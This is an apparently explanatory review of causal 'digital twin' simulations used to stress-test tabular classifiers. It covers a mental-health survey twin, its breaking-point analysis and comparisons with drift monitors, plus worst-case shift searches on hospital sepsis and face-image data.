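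which is zero if the matrices are equal. The *root mean square error of approximation* (RMSEA) adjusts it for the size of the table and of the model:

$$\mathrm{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\max\left(0,\ \frac{\chi^2 - df}{df\,(N-1)}\right)}.$$

The degrees of freedom, $df$, are the number of distinct variances and covariances minus the number of estimated parameters. If a model is correct, $\chi^2$ is about equal to $df$ and the RMSEA is close to zero.

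Lafrance and colleagues accept a twin if its RMSEA is at most 0.08. This limit tolerates a fair amount of error, since in a table of 1,001 rows it allows $\chi^2$ to be 7.4 times as large as $df$. The survey twin scored 0.0678 with 182 degrees of freedom, so it passes this limit but would fail the stricter one of 0.06 that psychometricians often use. They defend the looser limit by saying they want a representative simulator for testing classifiers rather than a theory of the survey. Another difficulty is that covariances between multiple-choice answers depend on how the answers are numbered. Moving "No answer" from one end of the scale to the other would change the covariances.

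The second comparison takes one variable at a time. For categorical variables it uses Cramér's V, which is 0 if the real and generated tables have the same share in each category and 1 if they have no category in common. The limit is 0.1. With two tables of equal size, a twin can therefore pass when 50% of the real respondents and nearly 60% of the generated ones answer yes to a yes-or-no question.

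For numerical variables they use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and they require a p-value above 0.05. Age is the only survey variable tested this way, and it passed. However, the p-value for age fell below 0.05 in eight of 21 samples generated later for the stress test, which doesn't alter age. If the distributions matched, this would happen about once. The eight results are not independent evidence, because all the samples were compared with the same reference data, but the mixture may reproduce ages only roughly.

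Finally, they trained XGBoost and a random forest, which both combine many decision trees, on real data. They then compared the classifiers' performance on held-out real data and on data from the twin. XGBoost's precision was 0.796 on both. The random forest's accuracy was 0.811 on the real data and 0.802 on the twin's data. This comparison is the most useful of the three for a stress test, because an inaccurate baseline would distort every result measured against it. None of the three comparisons would detect a reversed arrow in the causal graph that leaves the joint distribution unchanged.

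### The check on LUCAS

Nobody knows the survey's true causal graph, so Lafrance and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on LUCAS, which has a published graph. They report that the PC algorithm recovered this graph "from the data alone". The twin's RMSEA was 0.0152, and XGBoost's accuracy was 0.850 on real LUCAS data and 0.849 on data generated by the twin.

That description of the recovery can't be quite right. The independences determine the direction of eleven of the twelve arrows in LUCAS, but not of the arrow from genetics to attention disorder. Its direction must have come from a constraint, a software default or a lucky error in one of the tests. This affects only one arrow, and PC did find all the right connections.

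The paper also credits LUCAS to the wrong source. It cites *LUCAS* (Daza, Castillo and colleagues, 2021), which presents the "LUng CAncer Screening" dataset. This contains chest scans and clinical reports from 830 real patients, 72 of whom had lung cancer, but no causal graph. The "LUng CAncer Simple set" is the dataset with a known graph, a toy example that accompanied a 2008 competition on predicting the effects of interventions. Guyon and colleagues, who organised the competition, describe it in *Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge*. The error doesn't affect the numbers, but a reader who followed the citation might think the method had recovered the causes of cancer in real patients.

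Success on LUCAS mainly shows that the code works, because LUCAS has three advantages that the survey lacks. Its data were simulated from a graph without loops, they include every variable in that graph, and the simulated effects are mostly strong.

### Other ways to get a graph

A tester can skip the search and ask experts to draw the graph. Experts know things that are not in the table, such as which event came first or what nobody recorded. The hospital graph came from this kind of knowledge. But 23 variables make 253 pairs, and few experts would have a firm opinion on all of them. PC with constraints is a compromise between the two approaches.

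Lafrance and colleagues built their twins with DoWhy, a free Python library. *DoWhy-GCM* (Blöbaum, Götz and colleagues, 2022) describes the part that handles causal graphs. The user supplies a graph and a table of data. The library can then choose a type of equation for each variable, fit the equations, and generate data under interventions or compute counterfactuals. Users can also write their own equations. All of this takes a few lines of code. The code will run even if the graph is wrong, but the library includes functions that test the graph and the equations against the data.

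Other discovery methods direct more arrows than PC by assuming more about the equations. LiNGAM assumes that the equations are linear and that the noise is not normally distributed. If $X$ causes $Y$, the part of $Y$ that $X$ doesn't explain is then independent of $X$. When the equation is fitted in the wrong direction, the unexplained part still depends on the supposed cause, which identifies the true direction. With normal noise, both directions fit equally well. LiNGAM suits continuous measurements better than multiple-choice answers.

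NOTEARS treats the whole graph as a matrix $W$ of arrow weights, and searches for the matrix that solves

$$\min_W\ \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i - W^{\top}x_i\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{tr}\big(e^{W\circ W}\big) - M = 0.$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th row of the table and $M$ is the number of variables. The first term is the error in predicting each variable from its parents, and the second penalises large weights, which keeps the number of arrows down. The symbol $\circ$ means that each entry of $W$ is squared. The constraint holds exactly when the graph has no loops, so a computer can use ordinary optimisation instead of trying graphs one at a time.

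Paldino, Caelen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Domain Adaptation and Causal Discovery in Digital Twins*, applied NOTEARS to the factory moulding of plastic parts. They ran it separately on five production runs and kept only the arrows that appeared in more than half of them. Some of these arrows still contradicted what engineers know. One went from the mould temperature to how long the plastic had been dried. Others started from the "cushion" of material, which is a result of the process and doesn't influence the rest of it.

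They used the graph only to choose inputs for a classifier, and they point out that reversing the arrow from mould temperature would not have changed that choice. Errors in the graph matter more in a stress test. If a tester altered the cushion in a simulator with this graph, the simulated process would respond in ways that the real machine never would.

### Results on real tables

In benchmarks, researchers run discovery methods on data tables with a published graph and count how many arrows the methods get right. *TabCausal* (2026) introduces a neural network trained on many simulated SCMs and compares it with older methods. The F1 score in the table below combines precision and recall, counted over arrows instead of patients. The control puts the variables in a random order, then uses regression to choose arrows that respect this order.

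| Method | F1, simulated data | F1, 13 real tables | Average number of errors, real tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.50 | 0.18 | 29 |
| LiNGAM | 0.42 | 0.13 | 24 |
| NOTEARS | 0.56 | 0.16 | 29 |
| Random-order control | 0.24 | 0.24 | 60 |
| TabCausal | 0.81 | 0.32 | 29 |

On the real tables, PC, LiNGAM and NOTEARS have lower F1 scores than the random control, but they make about half as many errors. Even so, a simulator built on a graph with an F1 of 0.18 would lack most of the true arrows, have mostly wrong arrows, or both.

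*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods and used the same 13 real tables, so it is not an independent replication. It does show that success on simulated data doesn't guarantee success on real data. FoundCause, another pretrained network, had the highest F1 on the study's synthetic SCMs, 0.62, but only 0.21 on the real tables, where the best method reached 0.39. On simulated data with 30 variables, most of the improvement from adding rows came between 100 and 1,000 rows, and performance leveled off beyond 2,000. *FoundCause* (2026), which introduced that network, reports that it had the best average on a different mix of 14 real and semi-synthetic benchmarks, but the highest F1 on only three of them.

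These scores may be too pessimistic about a twin like the one for the survey, because the benchmarked methods had no expert constraints. Li and colleagues also caution that the published graphs came from experts or experiments, and that nobody has independently verified that they are the unique true ones. A method can therefore lose points for disagreeing with a mistaken graph.

*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) uses graphs from PC and two other algorithms, GES and SIMY, to generate test data from real tables, and measures how many generated samples come close enough to the real distribution. On Adult, a table of census records, PC succeeded 40% of the time and the other two did significantly better. On a table about students, GES had the lowest average. No algorithm was a safe default, so it is worth building twins from several graphs and comparing them on the table being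 modeled.

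## How is a classifier tested on it, and what does the test report?

Once a twin has passed its checks, Lafrance and colleagues gradually change one relationship in it and score a trained classifier at each step. They call this Causal Parametric Drift Simulation. In their main experiment, they used the survey twin to find how far the link between two answers could weaken before a classifier's precision became unacceptable.

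### From a coefficient to a breaking point

The tester multiplies one coefficient by $1+\delta$, as in the hospital example, so a negative $\delta$ weakens a parent's influence and a positive one strengthens it. For a more complicated scenario, the tester can change several coefficients at once, each with its own $\delta$.

The tester then generates a dataset $D_0$ from the unmodified SCM and further datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$ from increasingly modified versions, and runs the same classifier $C$ on all of them without retraining it. Let $M$ be a performance metric such as precision. A plot of $M(C, D_k)$ against $\delta_k$ is a *robustness curve*. The *breaking point* is the smallest change that pushes the metric below a threshold $\tau$:

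$$|\delta_{\text{crit}}| = \min_k\,\{\,|\delta_k| : M(C, D_k) < \tau\,\}.$$

The tester has to choose $\tau$ on practical grounds, such as how many false alarms the classifier's users would put up with, because the simulation can't supply it.

### The Self Help scenario

The classifier under test is the XGBoost model, which predicts whether a respondent has ever sought treatment. Lafrance and colleagues imagine that employees come to see professional treatment as inaccessible or useless. These employees still report that their condition interferes with their work, but they try to treat themselves. In the twin, interference with work is a parent of treatment. The simulation weakens its coefficient by up to 50% in 20 equal steps:

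$$\delta_k = \frac{k\,\delta_{\max}}{K}, \qquad \delta_{\max} = -0.5, \quad K = 20.$$

They chose this link because the two answers are strongly correlated. They expected that the classifier had learned to rely on it and so would flag many people who had not sought treatment.

The link may be so strong because the question begins "If you have a mental health condition", which leaves people without one nothing to report. In OpenML's *Mental-Health-in-Tech-Survey* (2022), a public copy of the 2014 responses, 264 of the 1,259 respondents left the question blank. The answer, or its absence, presumably indicates who has a condition, and people without one seldom seek treatment.

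Lafrance and colleagues set the precision threshold relative to random guessing. About half of the respondents had sought treatment (635 of 1,257 in the version of the data used by *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity* (2026)), so a classifier that flagged people at random would have a precision of about 0.5. The threshold is 40% higher, at $\tau = 0.7$. When a classifier has a precision of 0.69, 69% of the people it flags have sought treatment, so Lafrance and colleagues are too harsh when they write that a classifier below the threshold is not significantly more reliable than a coin flip.

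The table shows some of the 21 results, each computed on 500 simulated respondents.

| $\delta$ | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.789 |
| −0.100 | 0.801 | 0.838 | 0.803 |
| −0.150 | 0.683 | 0.836 | 0.738 |
| −0.200 | 0.739 | 0.822 | 0.774 |
| −0.250 | 0.707 | 0.839 | 0.771 |
| −0.275 | 0.678 | 0.847 | 0.756 |
| −0.300 | 0.644 | 0.789 | 0.734 |
| −0.350 | 0.717 | 0.789 | 0.739 |
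| −0.375 | 0.656 | 0.772 | 0.724 |
| −0.400 | 0.662 | 0.783 | 0.714 |
| −0.500 | 0.688 | 0.733 | 0.702 |

Precision clearly falls as the link weakens, but it does so unevenly, and this makes the breaking point hard to locate.

### Why there are several breaking points

Lafrance and colleagues put the breaking point at about −0.35, where precision averaged over the latest 300 respondents "consistently" falls below 0.7. They read this figure off a plot from a separate run, in which the twin generated 3,000 respondents without any change, 200 at each step of the weakening, and 3,000 more in the final state. The average covers one and a half steps, so it delays the crossing by only about 0.02.

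The breaking point in the table depends on the rule used to define it. Applied literally, the formula puts it at −0.15, where precision first falls below 0.7. When Lafrance and colleagues compare different inputs, they require three consecutive steps below the threshold, which puts it at −0.275, rounded to −0.28. If precision had to stay below 0.7 until the end, the breaking point would be −0.375, because precision is above 0.7 at −0.35, the only such step from −0.275 onwards.

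They also repeated the simulation 50 times with new random seeds and applied the three-step rule each time. The breaking point averaged −0.327, with a standard deviation of 0.063 and a 95% interval from −0.444 to −0.206.

Most of this disagreement is sampling error. The classifier flags about 270 of the 500 respondents at each step, so the standard error of its precision is just under 0.03. A straight line fitted to all 21 values falls by only 0.006 per step, so the random error at a single step is as large as the effect of four steps of weakening. A rule that depends on one, two or three particular steps will therefore give unstable results. The fitted line, which uses all the values, crosses 0.7 at about −0.30.

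The interval from the 50 repetitions understates the uncertainty in the breaking point. Lafrance and colleagues call it a bootstrap interval, but a bootstrap normally resamples the original data, and they reran the same twin with the same classifier. The interval reflects only random variation in the generated respondents, which they could have reduced by generating more respondents per step. It leaves out errors in the twin's graph and in its coefficients, which they estimated from about 1,250 real people. They advise treating the breaking point as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which seems right.

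The result also depends on the threshold. Lafrance and colleagues write that small changes to the threshold don't affect their qualitative conclusions, and under the three-step rule, moving it to 0.68 or 0.72 does leave the breaking point between −0.25 and −0.275. But with a threshold of 0.75 the classifier breaks at −0.125, and with 0.65 it never breaks. A company that adopts the method should probably look at the whole curve and decide how much loss of precision it can accept.

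### Which errors become more common

Lafrance and colleagues report that recall stays stable while precision drops by about 0.15, and they interpret this as a "decoupling" of the two metrics. Their stepwise results don't bear this out. Recall falls from 0.833 to 0.733, slightly more than precision does. (In a later part of the paper they say themselves that all eight of their metrics decline.)

They also report specificity, the share of people without treatment whom the classifier correctly leaves unflagged. Together with precision and recall, it is enough to work out how many respondents of each kind a sample contained. Averaging over several steps removes much of the noise:

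| Per 500 simulated respondents (rounded) | First five datasets ($\delta$ from 0 to −0.10) | Last five datasets ($\delta$ from −0.40 to −0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, sought treatment | 215 | 181 |
| Flagged, did not seek treatment | 60 | 89 |
| Not flagged, sought treatment | 42 | 58 |
| Not flagged, did not seek treatment | 182 | 172 |

The number of flagged people hardly changes, because the classifier and the distribution of its inputs stay the same. Fewer flagged people have sought treatment, as expected under the scenario. But more unflagged people have sought it, although nothing in the scenario would lead anyone to start. The increase among unflagged people offsets about half of the decline among flagged people.

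So the simulated change differs slightly from the one Lafrance and colleagues describe. Shrinking the coefficient makes interference a poorer predictor of treatment in both directions, and how much depends on how the answers are coded as numbers. To represent employees who give up on professional help, a tester could leave the coefficient unchanged and use the shift functions of Thams and colleagues to lower the log-odds of treatment only for people who report interference.

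The conclusion that XGBoost "over-relies" on the answer about interference is also questionable. When treatment depends less on interference, it becomes harder to predict from these answers for any classifier, even one that relies on each input as much as it should. The random forest that Lafrance and colleagues tested had a similar curve and a comparable breaking point, as we would expect if the difficulty lay in the data. To separate the two explanations, they could have trained a new classifier on data from each altered twin and compared it with the old one. If the new classifier did much better, the problem would lie in what the old one had learned. If it did no better, retraining would be pointless and the company would need other inputs. The simulator can easily generate the training data for this comparison.

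They also suggest reconsidering whether the classifier should use the answer at all. They did not train a classifier without it, so the experiment can't show whether removing the answer would help. A classifier without it might well have lower precision from the start than the present classifier has after the link weakens.

### Monitors that see only the inputs

Organisations that use classifiers often run monitors, programs that compare incoming data with older data and raise an alarm if the two differ. Lafrance and colleagues ran several on the simulated data to show that their method finds weaknesses that monitors miss. Two monitors checked single variables, one with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the other with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A third used principal component analysis to compress all the inputs into five numbers, reconstructed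 the inputs from them, and raised an alarm if the reconstruction became unusually poor.

None of these monitors could have detected the change, because treatment has no effects in the twin's graph, so changing its equation alters $P(Y \mid X)$ but leaves $P(X)$ unchanged. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *One or two things we know about concept drift*, call a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ real drift and a change in $P(X)$ virtual drift, and note that only virtual drift is relevant when there are no labels. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, also note that detectors restricted to the inputs cannot detect a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ unless the inputs shift too. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which is about models that rank stocks, proves that if only $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, no summary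 of label-free error predictions detects the change better than chance.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran a similar experiment on 1.37 million consumer loans. Four monitors tracked the borrowers' features, the model's scores, and two measures of its confidence. When Solozobov changed only the relation between features and outcomes, all four monitors necessarily showed a change of exactly zero, because their inputs stayed the same. Solozobov therefore presents the result as a check on a structural limit, and the monitors' lack of response in the survey experiment should be interpreted the same way.

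Lafrance and colleagues write that "no unsupervised drift detector raises an alert" in the scenario, but their results show Jensen-Shannon alerts at 14 of the 21 steps, starting at $\delta = -0.05$. Elsewhere they attribute these alerts to sampling noise, because the largest of 22 divergences will often exceed the limit by chance. That is plausible, and the alerts can't be a response to the weakened link. But a monitor that raises false alerts at two-thirds of the steps has a badly chosen limit, so this comparison shows little about how a well-tuned monitor would behave.

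They also say that the tests on treatment itself gave p-values well above 0.05 at every step, but at $\delta = -0.30$ the p-value was 0.004. The published metrics imply that only 41% of the respondents in that sample had sought treatment, compared with about half of the real ones. This looks mostly like chance, since the share was back at 50% two steps later. The low share also reduced precision at that step to 0.644, the lowest of any step. With equal numbers of treated and untreated people, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of 0.72. In any case, treatment is the label, so a monitor that tracks it needs labels.

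Real changes may be easier to notice than the simulated one. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), detectors that monitor only the inputs rely on the assumption that $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ often change together. If employees lost faith in professional treatment, their answers about their employer's resources or about discussing mental health with colleagues might also change. Treatment may also affect an input, such as whether people know their care options, in which case a change in who seeks treatment would show up in that input. The twin rules out the first possibility because the scenario changes only one coefficient, and the second because treatment is constrained to have no effects.

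### Monitors that wait for labels

A monitor that receives the correct labels can measure precision directly. In another comparison, Lafrance and colleagues gave such a monitor the labels immediately or after a week, a month or a year. It raised an alarm whenever precision was more than 0.05 below its initial value. They assumed that 300 people a day would pass through the classifier, so a step of 500 people lasts 1.7 days and the whole weakening takes about 33 days.

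With immediate labels, the alarm went off at step 6, stopped, and then stayed on from step 10. Delaying the labels by a week postponed the alarms by four steps. With delays of a month or a year, the alarm never went off because the simulation ended too soon. A month is 18 steps, so the first alarm would have come at step 24, but the simulation ends at step 20. Lafrance and colleagues present the lack of an alarm as an advantage of their own method, but it follows from the assumed speed of the change.

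Attitudes to therapy are unlikely to change that much in 33 days. If the same change took two years, each step would last about five weeks. A month's delay would be shorter than one step, and even with a year's delay the first alarm would come at step 16.

In some fields the delay is a serious obstacle. Solozobov gives the usual wait as 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit, where a lender may have to wait until the loan matures. This survey would have no such delay, because the question about treatment is on the same form as the others. *Time to Retrain?* also describes detectors that need labels for only some of the cases, which are more practical than labelling everything, but Lafrance and colleagues did not include such a detector.

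In this comparison, the paper lists its own method as if it were another monitor, one that gives an alarm from $\delta = -0.35$ onwards without needing any labels. But building the twin did require labels, because it was fitted to survey responses that included the answer about treatment. More importantly, the twin can't detect that the link is weakening among real employees. It can help a company decide beforehand which relationship to watch. The company could then ask a small sample of people about both interference and treatment from time to time.

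### Feature importance

Developers often decide which inputs to watch by using SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the individual inputs. The average size of an input's contributions serves as a measure of its importance. Lafrance and colleagues took the five inputs with the highest SHAP values and weakened each one's link to treatment by up to 50%. (The last of the five influences treatment only through another variable.)

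| Input | Average SHAP value | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with work | 2.06 | −0.28 |
| Family history of mental illness | 0.34 | None found |
| Knowledge of care options | 0.29 | None found |
| Employer provides mental-health benefits | 0.28 | None found |
| Employer provides resources on seeking help | 0.23 | None found |

The paper concludes that some important inputs cause no failure when their mechanisms change, and that SHAP can't reveal this. But SHAP ranks interference first, with a value six times the next highest, so anyone using the ranking to choose one input to watch would have chosen the same input as someone using the test results. The other four inputs matter much less to the classifier, so halving their influence unsurprisingly does little harm.

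An input with a low SHAP value and an early breaking point would be a more convincing demonstration, but Lafrance and colleagues left the 17 lower-ranked inputs untested. They also tested only weaker links, not stronger or reversed ones, so "robust" is too strong a word for the other four. Unlike SHAP, the simulation estimates how much performance the classifier would lose if a particular relationship changed by a particular amount.

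### Shuffled answers

Finally, Lafrance and colleagues compared the causal simulation with random noise, which they added to the unmodified simulated data by shuffling a growing share of the interference answers among respondents. Precision fell to 0.545 when they had shuffled all the answers, compared with 0.688 at the end of the causal simulation. They conclude that noise degrades the classifier faster because it destroys correlations indiscriminately.

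The two scales don't match, however. Over the same 20 steps, the share of shuffled answers rises from 0 to 100%, while the coefficient shrinks by only 50%. If we compare equal percentages instead, the difference disappears:

| Percentage shuffled or weakened | Precision, shuffled answers | Precision, weakened coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.754 | 0.801 |
| 20% | 0.734 | 0.739 |
| 30% | 0.704 | 0.644 |
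| 40% | 0.689 | 0.662 |
| 50% | 0.701 | 0.688 |

Equal percentages aren't directly comparable either, since shuffling half of the answers is a different operation from halving a coefficient. But the comparison provides no evidence that noise degrades performance faster, and it suggests that a simple shuffle would have revealed this classifier's same dependence on the same input.

The causal simulation still avoids the inconsistent records that shuffling can produce. A tester can also describe the weakened link to a domain expert and ask whether such a change is plausible. Both are good reasons to prefer the causal simulation, regardless of which curve falls faster.

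### Nobody has observed this change

Lafrance and colleagues made the change to the twin themselves, and the twin also produced the labels they scored the classifier against. If real answers arise roughly as they do in the twin, halving the coefficient for interference lowers this classifier's precision by about ten percentage points, and halving any of the other four coefficients doesn't push precision below 0.7. This is a reasonable basis for deciding which link to check first, but it doesn't show how likely the link is to weaken, or whether a real loss of confidence in therapy would resemble a smaller coefficient.

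Later data could have provided at least a rough check on the twin. Open Sourcing Mental Illness (OSMI) offers the raw responses to six further surveys, from 2016 to 2021, on its research page, *Mental Health in Tech Survey*. A researcher could train the classifier on the 2014 answers, test it on a later year, and see whether the twin reproduces the change in the classifier's performance. The samples shrink over time, from more than 1,400 people in 2016 to 180 in 2020.

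The questions also changed. *Wellness in the Workplace* (Huh, Goy and colleagues, 2021), a student project that merged the surveys up to 2020, shows two versions of the crucial question from 2017 on. One is about interference with work when the respondent receives effective treatment, and the other is about interference without effective treatment. Neither matches the 2014 question, so a researcher would have to decide how to combine them before testing the old classifier.

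The later surveys show no sign that people were generally becoming less likely to seek professional help. Huh and colleagues found that 66% of US technology workers in these surveys had sought professional treatment at some point, compared with about half of all respondents in 2014, and the share seemed to grow over the years. People chose whether to take part, and the wording of this question had also changed, so the increase may partly reflect who responded and what they were asked.

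## Can the most damaging change be searched for instead of guessed?

Lafrance and colleagues chose which links in the survey twin to weaken, and weakened them one at a time. This approach can miss a harmful combination of changes that nobody thought of. A tester can instead specify what may change and by how much, and have a computer search for the change that hurts the classifier most. The two methods that introduced this kind of search for individual mechanisms both reweight real records and generate no new data, which raises the question of when a tester needs a simulator.

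### The worst subset of real patients

In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2021, first posted in 2020), Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria look for the worst-performing part of an existing test set. Without further conditions, this search would be trivial, because the worst 20% of cases for a classifier with 80% accuracy are its mistakes, which don't correspond to any change in the world.

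So the user first names the variables whose distribution must stay fixed, $Z$, and the variables whose distribution given $Z$ may change, $W$. The method then selects a fraction $r$ of the cases with the highest average *loss*, a number that measures how bad a prediction is (here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). It can select cases only by their values of $W$ and $Z$, and the selected cases must have the same distribution of $Z$ as the whole test set. If $\mu(W,Z)$ is the average loss for cases with given values, and $h(W,Z)$ is the share of those cases that it selects, the worst-case loss is

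$$R_r = \max_{0 \le h \le 1}\ \frac{1}{r}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z) \mid Z\big] = r.$$

In the small hospital example, half of the patients are sick and the classifier flags everyone with a test order. If disease is held fixed and test orders are free to change, the method must keep equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. It first keeps those the classifier gets wrong, who are the sick patients without a test order and the healthy patients with one.

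| Share of patients kept | Sick tested | Healthy tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 80% | 66.4% | 33.6% | 66.4% |
| 50% | 46.2% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| 26.9% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Each row describes a different testing policy for the same mix of sick and healthy patients. A real table has more variables, many of them numerical, so another machine-learning model has to estimate the average loss $\mu$, and its errors would bias the result. Subbaswamy and colleagues correct for this bias and prove that the worst-case loss has valid confidence intervals if the estimates of $\mu$ and of the cutoff for selecting cases improve fast enough as the data grow.

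### Sepsis at two hospitals

They tested the method on a classifier that diagnoses sepsis from 17 features, including vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. The data came from 278,947 emergency-department visits to Hospital A, and 2.1% of the visits involved sepsis. Using 10,000 held-out patients, they kept demographics and disease status fixed and let the pattern of test orders change.

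Hospital B, in the same network, provided a check. Its patients were similar to Hospital A's, but its doctors ordered tests at a rate of 23%, compared with 11% at Hospital A. Among the worst subsets of Hospital A's patients, the one with a 23% testing rate contained 39% of the patients. The classifier's accuracy on that subset should be a lower limit for its accuracy at Hospital B. The two accuracies were roughly equal, and Hospital B's was well within the 95% confidence interval.

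Researchers rarely compare stress tests with a real second site, so this is valuable evidence, but it is only one comparison. The close match may be partly luck, since there is no reason to expect Hospital B's doctors to order tests in the way that most harms this classifier. Accuracy also isn't very informative for a condition this rare.

It is also doubtful that the simulated shift was purely a change in doctors' behaviour. Subbaswamy and colleagues explain that this interpretation requires the fixed variables to include everything relevant to the decision to test. Doctors presumably look at vital signs as well as demographics, but vital signs were not fixed. Selecting more tested patients would then also select more patients with worrying vital signs, whereas a new testing policy would not change anyone's vital signs.

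The same curves can help compare classifiers. A version trained to be stable under changes in test ordering did better on its worst subsets than the ordinary version did on its own worst subsets, but the difference was statistically significant only for subsets of 10% or less. The ordinary version also beat qSOFA, a simple warning score that clinicians already use, on every subset, even though these were the worst subsets for the classifier and not for qSOFA.

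A worst subset is a list of patients, and a hospital will want to know what they have in common. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) follows the search with a program that describes the subset in short rules. The framework was tested on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 admissions and 91 features that could define a subgroup. The model's ranking score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.986 overall and 0.919 on the worst 5% of patients. The rules picked out 13 subgroups, and the model did worst, at 0.81, on 562 patients with both anemia and nonspecific lung disease. An exhaustive search flagged 748 subgroups, including all 13, so the short list is easier to read but far from complete.

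### Bounding the change itself

Thams and colleagues object that a subset's size is a poor indicator of how realistic it is. In the hospital example, a worst case over 20% of patients, which may sound moderate, means that doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones.

They bound the change in the mechanism instead. Their shift function adds an amount that depends on $\delta$ to the log-odds of a test, and the tester limits $\delta$ to a set $\Delta$. The resulting family of distributions $P_\delta$ is the *robustness set*, and the search is for

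$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\mathbb{E}_\delta$ is the average under the shifted distribution. Several mechanisms can shift at once, each with its own parameters. Variables with categories can follow any conditional distribution, while numerical ones have to follow a standard form such as the normal distribution.

Computing the loss for a given $\delta$ requires no simulation. Only one factor of the joint distribution changes, so when we divide the new distribution by the old one, all the other factors cancel:

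$$w_\delta = \frac{P_\delta(v_1,\dots,v_d)}{P(v_1,\dots,v_d)} = \frac{P_\delta(o \mid pa_O)}{P(o \mid pa_O)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] = \mathbb{E}[w_\delta\,\ell].$$

This *density ratio* $w_\delta$ is the factor by which a given kind of record becomes more or less common. *Importance weighting* multiplies each real record's loss by its ratio and takes the average. If the hospital adds 1 to everyone's log-odds of a test, 1,000 real patients change as follows:

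| | Real records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 366 | 1.20 | 440 |
| Sick, untested | 134 | 0.44 | 60 |
| Healthy, tested | 134 | 1.86 | 250 |
| Healthy, untested | 366 | 0.68 | 250 |

The classifier is right about the first and last groups, which make up 690 of the 1,000, so its accuracy is 69.0%. Simulating new patients from the altered SCM gave the same figure.

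### When a few records carry all the weight

With importance weighting, a large change can leave the result dependent on a handful of records. A common rule of thumb divides the number of records by the average squared weight to estimate how many equally weighted records would give the same precision. In the example above, the 10,000 patients still give about the same precision as 8,400 equally weighted ones.

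Importance weighting is much less reliable when the shifted variable is numerical. Suppose age is normally distributed. Shifting its average by one standard deviation reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 patients to about 3,700. A shift of two reduces it to about 180, and a shift of three to about one. Thams and colleagues saw the same contrast in a simulated hospital, where importance weighting's estimates stayed close to the truth when testing policy changed but varied wildly when the average age changed a lot.

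Searching makes this worse, because an optimiser that maximises the weighted loss will tend to pick a $\delta$ for which the model happens to get a few heavily weighted records wrong. The weighted loss can also have many local peaks, so finding the highest is hard in general and may be infeasible when $\delta$ has many components.

### A simpler surface to search

Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near the original distribution by a quadratic function,

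$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where the gradient $g$ contains the slopes at $\delta = 0$ and the matrix $H$ contains the curvatures. They prove that both can be computed from the original data without any density ratios. For a shift that is the same for everyone, the gradient is an average conditional covariance:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell, O \mid pa_O)\big].$$

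This measures whether, among patients with the same parent values, those with a test order are misclassified more often. In the hospital example, a test order makes misclassification more common among healthy patients and less common among sick ones. The covariances are 0.197 for the healthy and −0.197 for the sick, so they cancel and the gradient is zero. Slightly increasing testing for everyone would prevent as many errors among the sick as it would cause among the healthy.

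The curvature is about 0.091. For an increase of 1 in the log-odds, the approximation gives an accuracy of 68.6%, close to the true 69.0%. For an increase of 3, it gives 32.2%, far below the true 55.1%. Thams and colleagues prove a bound on this error that shrinks as the shift gets smaller.

If the shift can differ between healthy and sick patients, the gradient is no longer zero. The loss rises fastest when doctors test more of the healthy and fewer of the sick, and the worst subsets differ in the same direction. The bound on $\delta$ limits how far the search can go in that direction.

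Finding the worst case within a given distance of the original distribution now means solving

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \lambda}\ \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

This is a *trust-region problem*, which means optimising a quadratic function inside a ball. Efficient algorithms can solve it exactly, even when the function curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. A tester can replace the ball with an ellipsoid to allow larger changes in some mechanisms than in others.

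### The face-image experiment

The main experiment tested a neural network that classifies gender from images of faces. Thams and colleagues wrote an SCM for nine attributes, such as age, baldness, lipstick and glasses, and used an image generator to produce faces with those attributes. They let the eight attributes other than gender change, with a separate parameter for each combination of values of an attribute's parents, for 31 parameters in all. Because everything was simulated, they could generate images under any shift and measure the classifier's true accuracy.

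With $\lambda = 2$, the search using the quadratic approximation found shifts that lowered average accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. A search using importance weighting found shifts that lowered it only to 88.9%. The approximation found the more damaging shift in 96 of 100 runs and took 0.01 seconds on average, while importance weighting took 2.14 seconds. In a typical run, the shift found with the approximation was also more damaging than any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

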